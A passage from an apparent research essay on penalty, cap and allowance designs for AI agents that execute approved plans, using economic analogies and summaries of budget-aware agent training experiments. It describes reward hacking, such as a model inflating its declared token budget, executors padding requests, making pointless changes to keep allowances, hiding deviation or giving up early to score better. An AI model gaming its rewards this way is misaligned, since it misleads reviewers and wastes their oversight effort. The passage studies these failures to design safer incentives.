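An executor that dislikes uncertain scores will also request more than the formula implies, so the reviewer knows only that the request has at least a 75% chance of being enough.

### A model that inflated its own budget

*SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained reasoning models to declare a token budget before answering each question. With one version of the reward, the declared budgets first came to match the length of the answers, but later in training they grew larger than the answers needed, which the paper calls reward hacking. This result concerns token budgets that nobody reviewed, so it applies to plan deviation only by analogy.

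The reward formula explains the padding. It accepts answers whose length is within a set tolerance of the budget, and gives a correct answer the most credit at the short end of that range. With a tolerance of 50%, the best length is half the budget. The model can therefore raise its reward either by shortening the answer or by declaring a larger budget. For a correct answer of 2,000 tokens, the formula gives these rewards:

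| Declared budget | Reward |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.75 |
| 3,000 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 1.00 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 |

The honest declaration earns 0.75, and doubling it earns 1. In the terms of the Soviet scheme, requesting a token carries no penalty and leaving one unused can bring a reward, so α is greater than β. The formula subtracts 0.4 if the budget exceeds the length of the original model's correct answer to the same question. But those answers were often much longer than necessary, which left room for padding, and there was no limit for questions the original model got wrong.

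The formula gives wrong answers the most credit at the long end of the range, to encourage further reasoning. A model that is likely to fail therefore gets more credit if it declares too little.

Li and colleagues responded by steadily reducing the tolerance from 600% to 10% during training. At 10%, the highest reward for a 2,000-token answer comes from declaring about 2,222 tokens. This padding still raises the reward from 0.75 to 1, but the declaration overstates the length by only 11%. A fixed tolerance of 20% also limited padding, but they found that a tight tolerance from the start made budgets collapse to the length of the answers before the model had learned how much to request. The table shows accuracy and mean length for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

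| Training | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH500 | AIME 2025 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.1%, 2,865 tokens | 74.9%, 5,327 | 22.2%, 14,444 |
| Fixed tolerance of 20% | 79.9%, 709 | 73.1%, 1,016 | 10.0%, 1,546 |
| Falling tolerance | 84.1%, 1,232 | 78.5%, 2,327 | 21.1%, 4,288 |

The fixed tolerance produced the shortest answers but cut accuracy on the hardest problems by more than half. A strict check on requests can therefore lead the executor to use too little of its allowance if the check applies before the executor can estimate its needs.

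### The ratchet effect

A reviewer who sees that an executor left units unused may reduce its next allowance. The cut is sensible if the first allowance was too high, but an executor that expects a cut has less reason to save. Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models an enterprise that weighs the reward for doing well now against the harder targets that will follow.

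Suppose the executor earns a credit of 8 points per unused unit, and the reviewer cuts each allowance by half of what was left over from the previous plan. Saving one unit earns 8 points now, but it lowers the next allowance by half a unit and the one after that by a quarter, reducing the credit from those plans by 4 and 2 points. A saving is therefore worth less when more plans remain.

| Later plans | Net value of saving a unit | Deviation in an ordinary job |
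|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 |

The executor starts with an allowance of 10 and deviates by 10, 10, 8 and 4 units over four ordinary jobs. The reviewer loses 12 in total, but would have gained 32 if the allowance had stayed fixed.

Under a hard cap, the same expectation can lead the executor to make pointless changes. With a cap of 15, it normally stops at 12 units. If its next allowance will equal whatever it uses now, three more changes would keep the allowance at 15. They lower its score on the present job by 4.5, but the 3 units they preserve would add 13.5 on the next job if the disruption there is serious. If the chance of that is 50%, the changes are worthwhile for the executor, but they leave the reviewer 28.5 worse off on the present job. An allowance that is too tight can also backfire. Weitzman notes that an enterprise with an impossible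 target may be tempted to fail badly to get an easier one.

These calculations apply only to an executor whose score covers several plans. An executor trained and scored on each plan separately has no reason to protect its later allowances.

The truthful-request scheme doesn't remove the ratchet, because a reviewer can still use past results to set the next rates. The Soviet reform weakened the ratchet by fixing the rates for five years, although the rules allowed changes in extraordinary circumstances. A reviewer could similarly keep the same rule for setting allowances across a large batch of plans, but any mistake in the rule would then last for the whole batch.

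Competition may also help. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which firms could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. The ratchet effect was substantial without labour market competition and almost disappeared with it, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. This result doesn't carry over directly, because an executor can't leave for another reviewer. But the reviewer could base each executor's allowance on what other executors used for similar plans, so that an executor's savings don't reduce its own next allowance. This works only if the executors don't coordinate, and copies of the same model might all choose to use more without communicating.

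## Combined designs and a side-by-side test of eleven objectives

A designer can use more than one of the three rules. For example, an objective can apply a small penalty to each unit used within the allowance and a larger one to each unit beyond it, while separate software stops the executor at a fixed limit.

*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed a similar combination for pollution control. Firms hold tradable permits, receive a payment for each permit they leave unused, and pay a higher charge for each unit of pollution beyond their permits. *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading* (2009) credits Roberts and Spence with showing that a pure tax and pure permit trading are special cases of this system. If the payment and the charge are equal, firms face the same price on every unit, as under a tax. If the payment is zero and the charge is prohibitive,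 the permits act as a cap.

### Two rates and a kink

Suppose the allowance is 4 units, and the executor earns 6 points for each unused unit and loses 10 points for each unit above 4. Each unit used within the allowance loses the executor 6 points of credit, so this is equivalent to a penalty of 6 on each of the first four units and 10 on each later one. A graph of the total penalty gets steeper at 4 units.

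The shape is useful when each unit of deviation does more harm than the last. Suppose the marginal harm to the reviewer after d units of deviation is 4 + d, which is 8 at 4 units, as in Weitzman's comparison when β is 1. The total harm from d units is then 4d + d²/2.

| Deviation d | Harm to the reviewer | Penalty of 8 per unit | Rates of 6 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
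| 4 | 24 | 32 | 24 |
| 6 | 42 | 48 | 44 |
| 8 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The two rates match the harm much more closely than the single rate does. The table below shows the resulting gain when the first unit is worth 8 or 16, with equal probability, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before.

| First unit worth | Penalty of 8: deviation, net gain | Cap of 4: deviation, net gain | Rates of 6 and 10: deviation, net gain |
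|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 4 |
| 16 | 8, 32 | 4, 32 | 6, 36 |
| Average | 4, 16 | 4, 16 | 4, 20 |

The penalty and the cap each miss the best amount of deviation by 2 units, while the two rates produce the best amount in both cases. The two rates would also produce the best amount, 4 units, if the first unit were worth 12.

A simpler version leaves out the low rate. With a free allowance of 2 units and a charge of 10 on each unit above it, the executor again deviates by 2 and 6 units. This allowance is smaller than the best cap, and the charge is higher than the best single penalty, because each now handles only one kind of error. But if the first unit were worth 12, the executor would stop at 2 units instead of 4.

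### Errors in the allowance or the rates

The combined schedule also limits the loss from setting the allowance badly. Suppose the burden is again a constant 8 per unit, and the reviewer doesn't know whether a job will be ordinary or seriously disrupted.

| Design | Ordinary job: deviation, net gain | Serious disruption: deviation, net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 4 | 4, 8 | 4, 32 |
| Cap of 10 | 10, −10 | 10, 50 |
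| Rates of 6 and 10, allowance of 4 | 4, 8 | 8, 48 |
| Rates of 6 and 10, allowance of 10 | 6, 6 | 10, 50 |

Choosing the wrong cap loses the reviewer 18 in either job, whereas choosing the wrong allowance under the two rates loses 2. The low rate keeps the executor from making changes worth less than 6 per unit even when it has plenty of allowance left, and the high rate lets it make changes worth more than 10 per unit even when it has none left. The executor therefore stops at most 2 units from the best amount, whatever the allowance.

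If the allowance is right, the schedule can work even when the rates are badly wrong. With an allowance of 4, a low rate of 2 and a high rate of 30, the executor still makes 4 units of deviation in the ordinary job. But the schedule offers little protection if the allowance is wrong too. With the same rates and an allowance of 10, the executor uses all 10 units and the reviewer loses 10.

A plain penalty of 8 would produce the best possible gain in both jobs, so a reviewer who can measure the burden and knows it is constant doesn't need a second rate. The combination is for a reviewer who has a rough idea of both the tolerable amount and the burden per unit.

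### Rising rates and several executors

A price with more steps can follow the harm more closely. *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) studies schedules in which the price of pollution rises in blocks. Some governments charge polluters this way, and water and electricity companies often use similar tariffs, most of them with only two blocks. For a single firm, a schedule that matches the harm from each additional unit produces the right amount of pollution, even if the regulator doesn't know what pollution is worth to the firm. In the example, a rate of 4 + d would do the same for an executor.

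The argument changes when the harm depends on several firms' combined pollution. Under a rising schedule, a large polluter pays more for its last unit than a small one, so the firms could produce the same total pollution at a lower cost by dividing it differently. Kennedy and colleagues find that the best common schedule is steeper when the regulator is more uncertain about costs across the industry, and flatter when the firms differ in ways the regulator can see. Their formulas assume that the regulator can observe pollution accurately and knows how quickly the value of an extra unit to a firm falls as the firm pollutes more.

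They interpret the 1976 proposal as block pricing in which firms can trade the unused parts of their blocks. Trading makes every firm face the same price for its last unit. Executors could trade units of deviation too, but this would suit only a reviewer who cares about the combined total of deviations. If a different person checks each plan, trading could give one person far more deviations than they can handle.

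Permit trading also discourages padding. A firm won't pay more for a permit than the charge it avoids, or sell one for less than the payment for leaving it unused, so the market price stays between the two. So a firm that buys permits it doesn't need gains nothing by leaving them unused. The truthful-request scheme works the same way.

That protection disappears if the reviewer grants units without a penalty and gives credit for unused ones. The reviewer can avoid this by writing the low rate as a penalty. A larger allowance then benefits only an executor that expects to use the extra units, each of which incurs a penalty of 6 points instead of 10.

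### A schedule with an enforced stop

For a plan executor, a full combination would have a low rate p₁ up to the allowance B, a higher rate p₂ above it, and a stop at C:

maximise V(d) − p₁·min(d, B) − p₂·max(d − B, 0), subject to d ≤ C.

Without the stop, an executor facing rates of 6 and 10 would still deviate by 90 units for the opportunity worth 100 − d. A stop at 15 keeps most of the approved plan intact.

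Each of the three parts protects against a different size of error. Suppose a faulty cost estimate makes worthless changes look valuable, and the allowance is 10. If each change appears to be worth 5, the low rate prevents all of them. If each appears to be worth 9, the executor makes 10 changes and the reviewer loses 80. If each appears to be worth 20, only the stop helps. It limits the executor to 15 changes and the loss to 120.

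The reviewer could base p₁ on the work of checking a routine change, p₂ on the work of checking one after the planned time has run out, and C on the point at which the plan would need approval again. Software separate from the executor should enforce C, since an imperfectly trained executor may exceed it. That software should stop the executor only between complete changes, so that it doesn't leave a database half moved.

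Like an ordinary penalty, the low rate gives the executor an incentive to hide deviation and to give up on jobs that need a lot of it. A reviewer who worries more about underuse than about small unnecessary changes should therefore set p₁ close to zero.

### An experiment with token, step and call budgets

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford trained agents with eleven objectives under otherwise matching conditions. Several resemble parts of the combined schedule. The budgets limited resources, not deviation from a plan, so the results apply to plan executors only by analogy.

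The agents were Qwen3.5 language models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests used AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps in which an agent writes Python code to carry out requests. The researchers trained separate agents with budgets for steps, generated tokens and API calls (requests to the apps). A step is one turn by the model, which can contain several API calls. The researchers also trained agents on BabyAI, a text-based grid world, with budgets for turns. The two model sizes and four kinds of budget gave eight settings.

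Each agent was trained with budgets drawn at random from a set of six. For AppWorld, the six ranged from the 1st to the 90th percentile of resource use by an agent trained only to complete tasks. The larger model's step budgets ranged from 10 to 29. The agent received a message with its total budget at the start and the remaining amount after each turn. Under every objective except one, training runs could continue past the budget, so the agent could be penalized for overspending.

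The training method ran each task eight times with the same budget and compared each run's score with the average of the eight. Unlike the method that may have contributed to LACONIC's collapse, it did not divide this difference by the spread of the scores, so a small penalty remained small.

### The eleven rewards

In the formulas below, R is 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failure, and u is the agent's total use divided by its budget. The overspend v is u − 1 if the agent exceeds its budget and 0 otherwise. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the penalty Λ separately for each budget, and the formulas show it at its highest permitted value, 1 for Rate and 0.5 for Dual.

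| Objective | Score | Success at half the budget | Success 50% over | Failure 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-Std | R | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trunc | R, with the run stopped at the budget | 1 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Gate | R if u ≤ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | R if u ≤ 1, otherwise −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Linear-Cost | R − min(1, u/2) | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Sigmoid | R − σ(2(u − 1)) | 0.73 | 0.27 | −0.73 |
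| Linear-Mag | R − min(v, 1)/2 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Exp-Mag | R·exp(−2v) | 1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | R + 1 − 2σ(2v) | 1 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Rate | R if u ≤ 1, otherwise R − Λ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Dual | R if u ≤ 1, otherwise R − min(v, 1)/2 − Λ | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

Trunc enforces a hard cap by cutting off the attempt, and Gate enforces one by zeroing the reward. Linear-Cost is a per-unit penalty that starts with the first unit. Within the budget, it is equivalent to giving credit for unspent units whether or not the task is completed, so an agent can raise its score by giving up early. Under Linear-Cost, an attempt that would use the whole budget is worth making only if its chance of success is above about 50%, while under Gate any chance of success is enough.

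No objective combines a low per-unit penalty within the budget with a higher one beyond it. Linear-Cost keeps the same per-unit penalty until use reaches twice the budget, after which further use adds no penalty. Sigmoid's per-unit penalty rises as the agent approaches its budget and falls again once the agent has exceeded it. Dual is the closest to a combined design. It applies a fixed penalty for exceeding the budget and a further penalty that grows with the excess, but it does not penalize use within the budget.

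### Rewards in DAPO, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

Three of these formulas are adapted from rewards other developers used to train language models. According to Lamb and colleagues, Linear-Mag comes from DAPO, a training system for long reasoning; Gate-Neg comes from Moonshot AI's Kimi K3; and Linear-Cost comes from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

DAPO penalizes an answer once its length enters a window just below a maximum. The penalty rises steadily from 0 at the start of the window to 1 at the maximum. With a maximum of 10,000 tokens and a window of 2,000, an answer of 8,000 tokens would lose nothing, one of 9,000 would lose 0.5 and one of 10,000 would lose 1. DAPO scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers −1. Lamb and colleagues use a range of 0 to 1, which is half as wide, so they halved the penalty to keep its relative size.

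They also ran the window from the budget to twice the budget, which can make the penalty much gentler than DAPO's. An answer 10% past the start of the window loses 0.05 under Linear-Mag, but would lose 0.2 on the same scale with the 2,000-token window above. Linear-Mag's results are therefore weak evidence about DAPO's penalty as its developers used it.

Kimi K3's developers used step-function rewards to train a separate expert model for each level of effort, then trained one model to reproduce the experts' behaviour. Lamb and colleagues instead trained a single agent to handle all six budgets.

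### Success, compliance and regret

The researchers measured utility and natural compliance at each budget. Utility is the share of runs that complete the task within the budget. Natural compliance is the share that end within the budget when nothing forces them to stop, whether or not they complete the task, so an agent that gives up immediately has perfect compliance but no utility.

The test compares objectives across budgets by their regret, which is how far an objective's utility falls short of the best objective's at the same budget. If the best objective completes 60% of tasks and another completes 55%, the second has a regret of 5 percentage points. Mean regret averages these gaps over the budgets within each setting, then over the eight settings. This average excludes GRPO-Std, whose reward ignores the budget.

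| Objective | Best or tied for best | Within 2 points of the best | Mean regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 10.8% | 38.8% | 2.92 |
| Gate | 12.4% | 39.8% | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | 11.6% | 39.3% | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 20.1% | 36.9% | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | 14.0% | 39.2% | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | 7.8% | 22.9% | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | 16.1% | 26.0% | 6.00 |
| Rate | 3.1% | 26.0% | 7.46 |
| Trunc | 6.6% | 20.5% | 7.56 |
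| Linear-Mag | 3.1% | 6.5% | 14.01 |

Training mattered more than the choice among the best objectives. Before training, the larger model completed 37% of AppWorld tasks within a budget of 36 steps and the smaller one 19%, even though both received a running count. With token budgets, the untrained larger model stayed within its limit in fewer than half of its runs. GRPO-Std improved on the untrained models, but its compliance was still weak. Budget-dependent rewards generally improved both measures further, though not every reward beat GRPO-Std in every setting.

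The six lowest mean regrets are within 1.4 points of each other, too close to rank with confidence because most of the comparisons used a single training run. The researchers repeated the training for two objectives, Linear-Mag and Sigmoid-Gate, with the larger model and AppWorld step budgets. The three Linear-Mag agents differed by about 10 points at intermediate budgets, while the three Sigmoid-Gate agents differed by only a few points and generally did better at tight and intermediate budgets.

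Linear-Mag's weak penalty probably explains much of its poor result. Exceeding the budget by 20% lowers the objective by only 0.1, so overspending by that much is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. Utility, however, counts every such run as a failure. A penalty on the excess has to be steep to reproduce a cap, and Linear-Mag's is the weakest of the penalties on overspending.

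Linear-Cost and Sigmoid, which penalize use from the start, had about the same regret as Sigmoid-Gate, which penalizes only the excess. This is little evidence about whether a low rate within the allowance is useful, because utility gives no credit for saving part of the budget. An agent that finishes a task in 10 steps scores the same as one that takes 25 if both are within budget, although the difference matters to a reviewer who has to check every change.

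### Cutting runs off and zeroing their reward

Trunc and Gate both give nothing for a task that the agent would complete only after exceeding its budget, but Gate's mean regret was 4.2 points lower. The difference is that Trunc ends a training run at the limit, whereas Gate lets the run continue and then scores it zero.

Suppose two of the eight runs succeed within the budget and the other six exceed it. The average score is 0.25, so the successful runs score 0.75 above average and the others 0.25 below. Under Gate, training discourages everything the agent did in those six runs, including its actions after the budget ran out, which Trunc excludes from training. Lamb and colleagues attribute Gate's advantage to this difference.

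The explanation fits compliance more easily than utility, since actions after the limit can't affect whether a task was completed within it. Discouraging those actions could still help if the same habits, such as making one API call per turn, also waste steps earlier in a run. The researchers didn't test the explanation separately. They also note that Trunc takes less computing time because it doesn't generate the rest of each overlong run.

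By analogy, a developer could let an executor exceed its deviation allowance in simulated jobs but score those jobs zero, then enforce a cutoff in real ones. Under Gate, however, the agent learns nothing from a successful run that was slightly too long. Rewards such as Sigmoid-Gate give such a run partial credit, which could help when an untrained agent almost never succeeds within its budget.

### A negative reward for overspending

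Gate-Neg generally had the highest natural compliance, but its mean regret was 6.00 points, compared with 3.33 for Gate. It scores an overspending success at −1 and a failure within budget at 0, so it can discourage attempts that have a good chance of succeeding.

Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of finishing within its budget, a 50% chance of exceeding it and a 10% chance of failing within it. Giving up scores 0. Under Gate, an attempt scores 0.4 on average, so the agent tries. Under Gate-Neg, an attempt scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 on average, so the agent scores higher by giving up. Switching from Gate to Gate-Neg therefore raises compliance on such tasks from 50% to 100% and lowers success from 40% to zero.

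Real agents won't follow this calculation exactly, and Lamb and colleagues say only that the penalty may make an agent more hesitant near its limit. But as with LACONIC's ceiling, a reviewer has to choose between finishing the job and staying within the allowance.

Gate and Gate-Neg penalize large and small overruns equally, yet the runs that exceeded the budget usually did so by relatively little. An agent trained to finish within its limit may end up close to it even when it fails. A developer therefore doesn't always need a penalty that grows with the excess to keep overruns small. However, an executor that has already forfeited its whole reward has no incentive to limit any further overrun.

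### A fixed penalty combined with a rising one

Rate and Dual both adjust a flat penalty for exceeding each budget, aiming to keep overspending to at most 5% of runs. Each budget has its own penalty so that an agent can't often exceed the tight budgets and make up for it on the generous ones. The caps on Λ ensure that a run that succeeds but overspends never scores below one that fails within budget.

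Dual's extra penalty for the size of the excess may explain why its mean regret was lower than Rate's (2.92 points versus 7.46). Suppose the budget is 10 steps and all eight runs fail after 12 to 20 steps. Rate subtracts the same amount from each run, so every run gets the average score and the agent learns nothing from the group. Dual subtracts a further 0.1 from the 12-step run and 0.5 from the 20-step run, so the agent learns that the shorter run was better. This situation is most likely early in training, when budgets are tight and the agent rarely succeeds.

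The combination did much better than either part alone, and Linear-Mag, which has only the rising penalty, had the highest regret of all. This suggests penalizing a plan executor both for exceeding its allowance and for how far it exceeds it. But Gate did nearly as well without an adjustable penalty or a measure of the excess, so a developer might reasonably start with Gate.

### Responses to a larger budget

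Agents trained with budget-dependent rewards generally used more steps and tokens when they had larger budgets, especially on hard tasks. Their API calls increased sharply with task difficulty but changed little with the budget.

The likely reason is that an agent can save steps by putting several API calls in one step, and save tokens by writing less reasoning before acting, without skipping any essential part of the task. With a budget of 10 steps, agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32 steps. GRPO-Std agents made about one call per step at every budget. An API-call budget counts each call separately, so putting several in one step saves nothing. If a task requires reading four messages and sending a reply, the agent has to make those calls whatever its budget.

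Deviation could behave either way, because a larger allowance permits more optional improvements but doesn't increase the number of changes a job requires.

In one BabyAI task with a budget of 7 turns, an agent finished in 4 by sending seven moves in a single turn. The instructions recommended grouping moves, so this wasn't cheating, but the agent made all seven without seeing the result of any. A plan meter that counted each batch of changes as one unit would encourage the same behaviour.

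### Limits of the comparison

The trained behaviour carried over to some new conditions. On 417 AppWorld tasks that were harder and included unfamiliar apps, the stronger budget-dependent objectives generally kept their advantage over GRPO-Std and the untrained models. Without retraining, they also generally kept it on ASTRA, a collection of 3,116 personal-assistant scenarios with step budgets from 2 to 14. The researchers gave ASTRA the same Python interface as AppWorld, which made it an easier test of transfer.

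All the agents came from one family of fairly small models, and all the tasks were simulated. Each agent managed only one resource, and its budget stayed fixed during a run, whereas a reviewer may raise an allowance halfway through a job. The prompts also gave advice on saving each resource. Lamb and colleagues didn't test this advice separately from the running count or the training, so the results measure only the whole combination's performance.

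More importantly for plan executors, these agents had no approved plan to follow. They also couldn't alter the count, so the experiment can't show which objective would best withstand an executor that hides its deviations or seeks a larger allowance.

No objective produced perfect compliance in every setting. Because training caps the penalties in Rate and Dual, agents trained with those objectives can keep exceeding their budgets in more than 5% of runs. The researchers conclude that a strict limit still requires a cutoff outside the agent.
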